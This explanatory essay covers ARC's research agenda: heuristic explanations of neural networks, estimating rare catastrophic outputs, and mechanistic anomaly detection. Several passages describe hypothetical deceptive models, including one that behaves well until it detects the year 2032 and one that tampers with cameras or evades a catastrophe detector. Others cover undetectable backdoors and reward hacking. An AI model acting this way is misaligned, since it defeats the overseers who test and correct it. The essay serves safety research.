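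Under the principle, default estimates can be wrong, but there is a reason when they fail badly, as there was for consecutive primes. In ARC's 2026 overview, the researcher Mike Winer similarly says that if there turned out to be only finitely many twin primes, he would expect a structural reason that the heuristic argument had missed.

The no-coincidence principle is also different from induction. If 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, induction would lead us to expect the same share in the next million. The principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which might or might not extend to later digits. In the discussion below *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC points out that induction could succeed even if the principle were false, which would happen if the excess continued forever for no reason.

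Christiano's main evidence is the history of science. For example, simulated billiard balls may drift to one side of the table, or a search algorithm may work 99% of the time when a rough analysis predicted 1%. He writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough for their analysis to match the experiment.

This record is impressive, but it covers regularities that people noticed and thought worth studying. One commenter objected that most true mathematical statements are arbitrary. For example, a simple program may run for a very long time before it stops, and the only explanation anyone can give is that they ran it and this is what happened. ARC replied that such cases are not surprising given how many programs there are. Ten bits can describe 1,024 programs, so an event with a probability of 1% should happen to about ten of them. The principle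 applies only when coincidences are much more frequent than such a count predicts.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he doubted its plan would work, raised Hadamard's conjecture as a harder case. The conjecture is that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. Matolcsi concludes that ARC has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that there is a simple reason for it that no one has found yet.

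### A conjecture about reversible circuits

The phrase "outrageous coincidence" makes the principle hard to argue about, so in February 2025 ARC published a formal conjecture about circuits. A reversible circuit turns a string of bits into a string of the same length, and different inputs always give different outputs, so the circuit shuffles all the strings of that length. ARC considers strings of 3n bits and asks whether a circuit has the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

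A random shuffle is extremely unlikely to have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For a random shuffle with n = 20, about a million inputs should break the rule, and the chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰. ARC's random circuits have n² layers of n gates, and each gate is a random reversible function of three bits, so there are fewer than 10⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such circuits when n = 20. If they behave like random shuffles, as cryptographers conjecture, we should not expect even one of them to satisfy the rule on every input by accident.

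Some circuits do have it. A circuit that flips every bit turns a string that ends in zeros into one that ends in ones, and anyone can see the reason. ARC's conjecture is that there is always a reason, and that an algorithm could recognize it. More exactly, there is a verifier V, whose running time is polynomial in the size of the circuit, that receives a circuit C and a string of advice π and either accepts or rejects, such that:

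- For every circuit C with the property, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

V may accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. Only 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, so the chance that none of them violates the property is about 1/e, or 37%. Since V has to accept every circuit that has the property, it has to accept circuits with this structure, including the 63% that lack the property.

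This leniency makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP, the claim that whenever the yes answers to a type of question have short certificates, so do the no answers. Most complexity theorists believe that claim is false, as does ARC. A verifier that never made a mistake would prove it, because a reversible circuit can encode whether a logical formula has a solution. Suppose the circuit leaves the last n bits alone if the first n bits solve the formula, and flips them if they don't. The circuit then has the property exactly when the formula has no solution, so the verifier could certify that any unsolvable formula has no solution, given a short piece of advice. With the 99% requirement, V only has to detect that a circuit isn't random in a way that might produce the property.

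ARC writes that it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change its research direction, if the conjecture is false for reasons other than its wording. Learning that the conjecture is true would be less informative, because it might be true for an uninteresting reason, such as advice that does not describe the circuit's structure.

### Attempts to prove or refute it

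An earlier version concerned ordinary circuits that always output 1. ARC dropped it, partly because V could check such a circuit by running it on a few random inputs, and partly because many random circuits are constant anyway. (About one in twenty of the eight-input circuits in Hilton's example always outputs TRUE.)

ARC did prove a similar statement about triangles in graphs. The random graph has three groups of n points, and a line joins two points from different groups with probability about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, such a graph has about a million triangles. The theorem covers graphs with far more triangles than that, well over ten million in this case. One verifier accepts all of these graphs when given suitable advice, and it does little more work than reading the list of lines. For almost every random graph, no advice would make it accept. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the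 result to larger polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the idea and turned to circuits.

For reversible circuits, the evidence is limited to small experiments. ARC sampled small circuits that had the property, and in each case the reason was obvious from looking at the circuit. For large circuits, ARC relies on the same intuition as Gowers. In a set of rough notes, *refuting NCP*, awestover tried several possible counterexamples and marked the first ones as not counting. None of the later ones led to a refutation.

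*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that if NP equaled coNP, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP, which is a major open problem in computer science. The same post shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% could be raised as close to 100% as we like by giving V more time. Its author leans towards thinking that the conjecture is false. ARC believes that a proof is also unlikely, because nobody could rule out that some enormous circuit has the property by chance. It hopes instead to find a particular verifier that seems to work.

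Reversible circuits may also differ from neural networks in ways that matter. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a version for neural networks. The network has 2n input bits and n output numbers, and every input makes at least one output positive. This is surprising because each output of a random network is negative about half the time, so about 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ inputs should make all the outputs negative.

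This version makes sense only if random networks behave somewhat like random functions, and many don't. Aaronson and his student John Dunbar worked out the condition in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). In networks exponentially wider than they are deep, the outputs for two different inputs quickly become uncorrelated if and only if the activation function averages zero over a Gaussian input. ReLU averages 0.399, so a deep random ReLU network tends toward a constant function. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU fixes this.

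Aaronson stresses that the paper only makes it possible to ask the question properly, and he is skeptical about the answer. When a network does have such an unlikely property, he thinks the default may be that the reason is "totally inscrutable and obfuscated". His view may be closer to ARC's than it seems, because the first bet requires only that a reason exist, even if nobody could recognize it without help. The second bet concerns whether anyone can find it.

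### Explanations that exist but stay hidden

The strongest argument against the second bet comes from indistinguishability obfuscation, which would disguise how a program works and so could hide an explanation. It guarantees that if two programs have the same length and give the same output on every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their disguised versions apart.

Let H be a function that stretches an n-bit string into a 2n-bit string that looks random. Program A always returns 0. Program B returns 1 if H(x) equals a fixed string y, and otherwise returns 0. There are two ways to choose y:

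- Choose y at random. H has at most 2ⁿ outputs among the 2²ⁿ possible strings, so y is almost certainly not one of them. B then always returns 0, just like A, and nobody can tell their disguised versions apart.
- Choose a secret string s and set y = H(s). B now returns 1 when the input is s. Since H(s) looks random, nobody can tell this version of B from the first one.

It follows that nobody can distinguish a disguised program that always returns 0 from one that returns 1 on a secret n-bit trigger s. Yet s is an excellent explanation of the second program. A network's weights can encode any such program, so a method that had to explain arbitrary finished networks would fail.

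There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to disguise the network it produces, so the example shows the worst case, not the usual one. Researchers also disagree about how easily someone could deliberately disguise a network's workings. Aaronson cites a 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, which argued that a developer can plant an undetectable backdoor in certain kinds of machine-learning models. Other researchers have since pointed out technical problems with the paper. But ARC wants a method that works even on a model that training has shaped to deceive its developers, so it cannot assume that the trained weights are easy to read.

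### Recording structure during training

ARC replies that developers don't have to start from the finished weights. Someone who watched the author of program B choose s would have the explanation without breaking any cryptography. Similarly, ARC hopes to monitor training and record each new piece of structure as gradient descent adds it to the weights. Winer believes that any method that has to withstand an adversary needs this kind of monitoring.

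The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle expresses this hope by limiting the search for advice to a fixed multiple of the training compute. The advice's length is still limited, so an algorithm that watches training cannot store the whole history and has to decide at each step what to keep.

Eric Neyman of ARC turned this into an abstract question, which Aaronson describes. Let x be the training data together with all the random choices made in training, and let f(x) be the trained model, which is much shorter than x. Suppose some facts about the model are easy to compute from x but not from f(x). Is there always a digest of x, about as long as the model, from which those facts are easy to compute?

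Aaronson found a possible counterexample in the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. Let N = pq, where p and q are large secret primes, and let the model be the remainder of bˣ on division by N, for some fixed b. Someone who has x can compute the remainder of cˣ for any other base c. A short digest of x is enough for this, because only the remainder of x on division by (p − 1)(q − 1) matters. For example, let N = 3 × 11 = 33, so that (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20, and let x = 1,003. The digest is 3, so 2¹⁰⁰³ leaves the same remainder as 2³, which is 8, and 5¹⁰⁰³ leaves the same remainder as 5³, which is 26. But computing the digest requires p and q, and nobody knows how to find them efficiently for large N. Aaronson does not know of any other digest that is easy to compute.

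This does not refute the "train and explain" version, which concerns averages of outputs that the trained network can compute. In the RSA example, by contrast, no one can compute the powers of c from the model alone. But the example does show that watching the whole process may not be enough if the observer can keep only a short record. The cryptographic argument is therefore weaker against ARC's plan than against interpretability of finished networks, but it still applies to some extent.

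Good advice might look like the series of descriptions Winer proposes for AlphaZero, which starts with a short program that repeats the training and continues with longer programs that run faster. He suspects that writing such a series is closely related to watching training, since recording structure as it forms also builds a description of how to produce the network. He says ARC does not fully understand the connection.

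Monitoring also can't capture structure that formed before it started, which is a practical problem because developers often continue training older models. Matolcsi asked what would happen if ARC finished its method and then found that a company was only training an old model further. He thought this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

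### Facts about the world

Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn from human text, and Matolcsi thinks this is where ARC is most likely to fail. His example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which continues "Barack" with "Obama". The pairing comes from American political history, which is not in the network. An explanation of GPT-2 therefore has to accept it as an unexplained fact about the training data, which Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity.

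Once an explanation may include some brute facts, it needs a rule for which ones. Someone could also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, and would then have explained nothing that matters for safety. Outside tools raise a similar question. If a model solves problems by running Python code, an explanation of its success has to account for the Python interpreter, which is not part of the network either. (Matolcsi has a further objection about which behaviors an explanation should cover.)

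An ARC researcher first replied that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would probably be useful even without an answer to this question. After more thought, the researcher agreed that ARC cannot avoid the question in any realistic application to alignment, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026. When Matolcsi worked at ARC, its researchers expected to treat even some logical facts as brute, such as a queen being worth nine pawns. Christiano now thinks that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation, including how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. He would allow brute facts only about data from an unknown distribution, and the explanation should use the simplest facts sufficient to derive the network's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact,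 but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts would rule it out as a starting point.

In ARC's overview, Winer similarly proposes that researchers learn the data distribution from samples but analyze the network mechanistically. His reason is that training has optimized the network's weights to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimized the world in this way unless someone has deliberately poisoned the data.

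Suppose the input to a single ReLU neuron is Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean that happens to be 0. The black-box method runs the neuron on T samples and averages the outputs, with an expected squared error of 0.341/T. The second method estimates the input mean from the samples, then calculates the neuron's average output with the formula for a Gaussian input, without running the neuron. The estimated mean has an expected squared error of 1/T. Near zero, the neuron's average output changes half as fast as the mean, so the second method's expected squared error is about 0.25/T. It reaches the same accuracy as the black-box method with 27% fewer samples.

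The gain depends on knowing beforehand that the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1. Nobody has such a formula for what people type into a chatbot. ARC would have to learn that distribution with a machine-learning model, and Christiano acknowledges that it would then matter how well the model's account of the world holds up in new situations. The proposal therefore leaves researchers with less to take on trust, but they still have to trust what they learned about the world from samples. That is easier to accept than trusting a sample of the network's own behavior, provided that the two can be separated. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on these problems, though they have recently become definite technical questions. Christiano wants to postpone them until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, because he expects that if the plan fails, it will probably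 fail there too.

### What is missing, and the odds

As of June 2026, ARC had no non-trivial, fully understood example of using structure to improve an estimate. It also had no catalog of the kinds of structure that occur and no settled way to write them down. Winer describes this part of the research as full of half-baked thoughts. ARC has come closest with the analyses of the 10- and 32-parameter networks, but its researchers found those explanations by hand, and the effort required was unrelated to the compute used in training.

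The second bet is about how the effort needed to find explanations grows as phenomena become more complex. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, and Christiano hopes it can find their explanations too, once someone knows how to set up the search. He concedes that the history of mathematics gives only some reason for optimism, and he puts the odds below 50%. The comparison also leaves out how much more effort it can take to prove a statement than to propose it. Fermat wrote down his last theorem in a sentence, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it, though the heuristic argument that it is probably true takes only a few lines.

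In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data, and to use them to answer questions that sampling can't. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Matolcsi puts the chance that the full plan works at close to zero, and recalls that his colleagues at ARC usually put it between 10% and 20%.

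These figures are personal judgments, not calculations. But Christiano thinks the bet is specific enough that failure would be visible. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, by about the summer of 2027.

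## Predicting rare failures and detecting anomalies

If ARC learns to find heuristic explanations, it hopes to use them for low probability estimation and mechanistic anomaly detection. Low probability estimation is estimating how often a network will do something too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. Mechanistic anomaly detection is checking whether the network produced a particular output for the usual reasons.

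*Competing with sampling* illustrates low probability estimation with an AI system and a catastrophe detector, a second program that reads the system's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each condition holds on one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

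Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately with about a million runs, or about 3 million in total.

Three million runs, one million for each condition, is the minimum. A one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of never occurring in a million runs, and if that happens to any of the three, the estimate is zero. With 100 million runs per condition, the estimate would typically be within about 17% of the truth, and the total of 300 million runs would still be over three billion times smaller than 10¹⁸.

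The accuracy of the estimate depends far more on whether the three conditions are independent than on the number of runs. If a single cause made all three hold together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸.

### Why very rare failures matter

Such rare failures matter partly because a model may answer many queries. If it answers a million queries a day and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, it will give one harmful answer a day on average.

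The other reason is that inputs change after testing. Attackers search for inputs that cause failures, and ordinary circumstances change too. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If one test input in a billion contains convincing evidence of that date, the model fails about once in a billion tests, but in 2032 it would fail on nearly every input.

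In the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), Mark Xu argues for estimating the probability of such failures, and says the estimates don't have to be precise. A deceptive model that recognizes tests almost perfectly will still occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. A benign model will practically never cause one by accident, because catastrophic actions are complex. Even a rough estimate could therefore be enough to distinguish the two models.

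This works only if the test distribution gives the dangerous inputs nonzero probability. Xu suggests adding noise to the training inputs, or generating inputs the way a red team (people who search for failures) does. But a model might misbehave only when it sees something that testers cannot imitate, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet. ARC hopes to cover such cases by building everything the model learns in training into the estimate. This depends on the unproven plan to record structure as it forms.

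### A test on small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the problem experimentally in three transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. The rare event was a particular token (a word or piece of a word) becoming the model's top prediction. They drew the input tokens independently from one of eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code, and English and Spanish words.

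*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. It used 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to the equivalent of 65,536 runs, so random sampling would usually have returned zero.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests four methods, two of which use importance sampling. This means drawing some inputs more often than they really occur, then correcting for it. Suppose a model outputs the target token only when the last input token is "zebra", which happens once in a million inputs. If we choose "zebra" half the time, half the runs succeed. We weight each success by the true probability of "zebra" divided by the probability we used, which is 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶,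 so the average over all runs is 10⁻⁶, the right answer. The first method raises the probability of each input token according to how much it increases the target's score on average, and treats the positions as independent. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't need to find an input that causes the event. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The more interesting one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, applies the presumption of independence:

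1. Record the model's final activations on n random inputs.
2. Split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favors the target token and one containing everything else.
3. Treat the two parts as independent, and combine each first part with each second part to make n² artificial activations.
4. Calculate what share of these would make the target the top prediction.

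With n = 65,536, there are about 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the target wins only when both parts take unusual values, each occurring once in 30,000 inputs. Each value should appear about twice in the recorded activations, although the two occur together only once in 900 million inputs. The gain comes from the same multiplication as in the three-conditions example.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss:

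p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the loss penalizes underestimates more. An estimate of zero scores infinity, so the researchers adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew.

Both importance-sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the bell-curve method. All four beat the best constant guess, which stood in for random sampling, though the bell-curve method only barely did. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the random walk did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there.

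Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which is based on the presumption of independence, beat sampling but did worse than a search for bad inputs. Its limited success doesn't quite count as a success for mechanistic estimation, because it takes its activations from samples and assumes they are representative, which ARC's informal rule forbids. Only the recombining step resembles a heuristic argument.

Wu and Hilton still prefer methods that don't require finding an input that produces the rare output. For example, no search could find an input with a chosen SHA-256 hash, but treating the hash as random gives the probability of that output. If developers train a model to lower a failure probability estimated by importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which they find failures and train the model not to repeat them. Training against an estimate that needs no examples could also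 reduce failures nobody has found.

### Follow-up work

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, showed that the ranking of estimation methods depends on how they are scored. They objected that the fitted adjustment uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. Quadratic Logit Decomposition never returned zero, but it overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. This is probably because uncorrelated activations need not be independent, and real activations include more extreme values than a normal distribution would.

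They designed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also introduced a method based on multilevel splitting, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, 30 steps that each have probability 1/2 give about one in a billion. The algorithm starts with artificial activations drawn from a fitted distribution and discards those furthest from producing the target token. It copies the survivors, changes the copies at random without letting them drop below the cutoff for survival, and repeats until they produce the token. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each step.

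With a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimates may well be preferable in a safety test, but a method that always guessed high would be useless, so this result is only weak evidence in its favor.

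Like the older method, the new one fits a distribution to sampled activations, and by default it treats their coordinates as independent. It can also generate activations that no text would produce. The comparisons are least reliable for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its "true" probability is uncertain by about 48%. Both studies tested only single-token outputs from models with at most four layers. Methods that work on activations are now competitive on this benchmark, but nobody has shown that they work on the kind of model that might cause a catastrophe.

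Researchers have gone further with modern models by estimating something easier, the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given query. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal thousands of times and then a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful queries to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when it always chose its most likely next word, but 74% of the queries got at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer, they altered the model's activations to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version and reweighted the results. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate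 probabilities of about one in 10,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted the risk from queries they hadn't tried. They measured how likely each query in a small test set was to produce a harmful answer, then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

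Both methods are useful to a company about to release a chatbot, but they are statistical and don't explain why the model fails. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, so their forecast would miss a model that starts misbehaving only in 2032. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. ARC's own estimates of the probability of rare outputs, made from the weights alone, have beaten sampling only on random networks.

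### Connections that an estimate can miss

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why those estimates can't be extended to a trained network by modeling it one layer at a time. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input in the first layer, computes the same function again in the second, and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the output is always 1. But an estimator that keeps only a summary of the first layer has no record of how the first answer depended on the input. If the function gives "yes" on half of all inputs, the estimator treats the answers as independent coin flips and puts the chance of agreement at 50%.

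One commenter on the post worried that this error would make dangerous models look safe. Suppose a model plans to act harmfully once someone has factored a famous large number, and it runs many checks to make sure nobody is fooling it. An estimator that treats 20 such checks as independent coin flips puts the chance that all of them pass at about one in a million. But a single event makes them all pass. Each further check doubles the error.

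Xu proposes that the estimator detect when several parts of a network compute the same thing and treat their result as one coin flip. This requires modeling all the layers together, which creates a second difficulty. Some networks check their own activations for consistency. If the estimator allows combinations of activations that no input can produce, it will wrongly assign those checks some probability of failing. If it allows only combinations that some input does produce, it can't represent reasonable uncertainty. Suppose that half the functions in some family always return 0, the other half return 1 on a single input out of 2ⁿ, and nobody can efficiently tell which is which. A sensible estimate of a function's average output is 1/2 × 2⁻ⁿ, but an estimator limited to activations that actual inputs produce has to return zero unless it finds the input that gives 1.

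Xu concluded that estimates should come from summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, that don't have to fit any single distribution. Cumulant propagation on random networks works this way. Finding the connections that training created is still the hard part for trained networks.

### Tampered cameras

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to catch cases where an output looks normal but is produced for a different reason than usual. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and its developers reward it when the cameras show the diamond in place. Normally, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. But a thief, or the AI system itself, could tamper with the cameras so that they keep showing the diamond after it is gone.

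The proposal is to explain why the cameras show the diamond in a set of ordinary cases, then check whether that explanation accounts for the picture in each new case. The ordinary explanation depends on the diamond being in the room. If something else produced the picture, the case is an anomaly, even if nobody has seen the kind of tampering involved before.

The three-neuron network g, which differs from |x| when x is above 5, is a small example of the same thing. At x = 3.2, g returns 3.2. At x = 5.2, the first neuron contributes 5.2 and the third subtracts 2, so g again returns 3.2. The output looks normal, but an explanation based on the first two neurons predicts 5.2, and the mismatch shows that the third neuron is active.

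Deciding what should count as a different reason is much harder in a large network. The Llama3-8B neuron for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 is rarely active, but it is not suspicious. A detector that flagged every unusual mechanism would constantly raise false alarms, but one that ignored rare mechanisms would miss the third neuron of g.

In ARC's 2026 overview, Winer writes that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He says he can't begin to explain how it would work, and doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while ARC studies why models achieve a low loss. Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, but he thinks that if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward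 hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Estimating how often a model causes a catastrophe requires a definition of catastrophe that a program can apply. This objection applies as strongly to estimates as to proofs.

Wu and Hilton point out that formal definitions can cover more than they seem to. For example, "the model writes buggy code" can be defined formally as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. *Competing with sampling* similarly describes a hypothetical catastrophe detector in which several copies of GPT-5 investigate a model's output together. Xu narrows the definition to behavior that must never occur, such as destroying all life on Earth, and excludes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

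Using another AI system to detect catastrophic actions makes the problem precise, but the detector can be wrong. A model smarter than the detector might find catastrophic actions that look harmless to it. The detector also makes the estimate harder to calculate, because it becomes part of the network to be explained and may be much larger than the original model.

ARC's first answer is that the detector can be weak. Even a model that tampers skillfully might get caught one time in a trillion. Sampling would never find that case, but a good enough estimator could detect the small probability, and developers could then train the model to lower it. However, the model can lower that probability either by tampering less often or by tampering more carefully.

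Anomaly detection is supposed to close this gap by separating actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions the model chose because they look harmless. So ARC's best answer to the objection depends on the part of its plan that nobody has yet defined. Another partial answer, from Winer, is that the estimator should learn every fact the model learns. If a model knew that a new refrigerant would destroy the ozone layer, the estimate would reflect that even if no human knew it.

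This would help predict an action's consequences, but someone would still have to decide which consequences are bad. ARC's tools would need a mathematical function that scores outcomes, even if it were too slow to run. Winer leans towards an AI that keeps its user safe and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgment. The AI would have to improve the world without manipulating that judgment, and he considers distinguishing improvement from manipulation a real technical problem. He calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

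## Does the approach avoid the long-tail problem?

Low probability estimation and anomaly detection both need an explanation that covers mechanisms a network seldom uses, because a failure that developers never see may come from one of them. This brings back the long-tail problem, because the parts of a long explanation that matter most for safety may be the easiest to leave out. Llama3-8B's arithmetic is probably not an unusual case. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes a network's structure, predicts that learned programs will often behave like "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics".

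ARC's posts contain the pieces of an argument that heuristic explanations avoid the problem. It has four premises:

1. An explanation doesn't have to be short or readable, and may be as large as the network.
2. The parts of a network that nobody has explained get a default estimate instead of a worst-case bound.
3. Where no better account exists, a lookup table counts as the explanation.
4. An algorithm finds the explanation and uses it, so no person has to follow it.

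If all four hold, a long tail makes an explanation larger and means it takes more compute, but does not rule it out. It would no longer matter that no person can hold all the detail in a network, which was a reader's objection to Leo Gao's goal of full understanding. According to *Competing with sampling*, most interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that a person can have, while ARC wants a full understanding that an algorithm can have.

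The argument deals well with the limits of human readers and the pessimism of proofs, but it is much weaker on whether an algorithm would find the rare mechanisms that safety depends on.

### A thousand memorized facts

Under ARC's surprise accounting, a lookup table is good enough if no other explanation has lower total surprise.

Suppose a network answers 1,000 questions correctly, and each question has 1,024 equally likely answers. Each correct answer carries 10 bits of surprise, so with no explanation the total is 10,000 bits. A table of all the answers removes this surprise but takes 10,000 bits to write down, so the total stays the same. If the facts are unrelated, no other explanation lowers the total either, and ARC accepts the table.

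Now suppose that a rule, which takes 500 bits to state, gives the right answer to 900 of the questions. The explanation also has to identify the 100 exceptions and give their answers. The number of ways to choose 100 questions out of 1,000 is about 2⁴⁶⁴, so identifying them takes about 464 bits, and their answers take another 1,000:

500 + 464 + 100 × 10 = 1,964 bits.

This is about a fifth of the table's total, so the table is no longer good enough.

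An explanation can also leave the exceptions out. It can assign a probability of 90% to the rule's answer on every question and spread the other 10% evenly over all 1,024 answers. Each of the 900 questions that fit the rule then leaves log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15, bits of surprise, and each exception leaves about 13.3 bits.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
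| None | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Table of all the answers | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Rule and a list of exceptions | 1,964 | 0 | 1,964 |
| Rule alone, with 90% confidence | 500 | 1,469 | 1,969 |

The last two totals are almost equal because, under surprise accounting, the exceptions add to the total whether or not the explanation lists them. They make up three quarters of the total, although they are only a tenth of the facts.

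A rule that covers fewer facts saves fewer bits. A 500-bit rule beats the table only if it covers at least 95 of the 1,000 questions. A rule for just ten questions saves 100 bits on their answers, but picking those ten out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, so the rule itself must fit in 22 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. The far end of a long tail therefore looks much like a list of unrelated facts. The exceptions are small rules that also determine where they apply, like the Llama3-8B neuron that responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180.

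The ruling on tables is reasonable, but it is hard to know when it applies. A table covers only the questions in it and does no better than chance on new ones, so someone who settled for the table when the 500-bit rule existed would get most new questions wrong. As a safeguard, ARC compares the total surprise with the bits of optimization, but for a trained network researchers usually know only that the bits of optimization cannot exceed the size of the weights. If the network has 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, the limit is 32,000 bits. The 10,000-bit table is well within that limit, so researchers could not tell from the comparison that an explanation five times shorter exists.

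### Learned structure and unstructured detail

Christiano made ARC's position on the tail more definite in 2026. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, a reader suggested understanding small models completely, then dropping unnecessary detail while scaling up. Christiano replied that ARC wants "an exhaustive fine-grained understanding" and does not expect to ever drop detail, but expects to handle larger models by spending more compute.

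He added that ARC wants to capture all the structure a model has learned, but thinks the model's behavior also contains an exponential amount of unstructured detail, which no explanation could list. For this detail, ARC wants algorithms that capture it more finely as they get more compute.

Training selected the 1,000 memorized answers, so they are learned structure and all belong in the explanation. The network also produces outputs for a vast number of meaningless strings it was never trained on. If those outputs follow no pattern, the estimator treats them as random by default and computes as many as its budget allows. ARC's circuit in which only 10 of 100 inputs matter works the same way.

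ARC accepts the learned part of the tail and claims that its size is manageable. Memorizing 10,000 bits of unrelated answers takes at least 10,000 bits of weights, so the table of answers fits within the length that ARC allows for advice. Christiano hopes that for a structured network with a trillion parameters, a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters would be enough to answer typical questions about the network. A specially chosen question that takes n bits to specify may need about n more bits of advice.

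### When small effects point the same way

An estimate does better than a proof on a long tail because unrelated errors partly cancel. Suppose, though, that each of n ignored effects has a random part of size ε and also leans slightly in the same direction, by an amount δ. The total is then roughly

nδ ± √n × ε.

The shared bias δ matters as much as the random part once it reaches ε/√n. That threshold is 1.8% of ε for the 3,200 neurons behind one arithmetic operation in Llama3-8B, and 0.1% of ε for a million effects. As the tail gets longer, a weaker shared bias can spoil the estimate.

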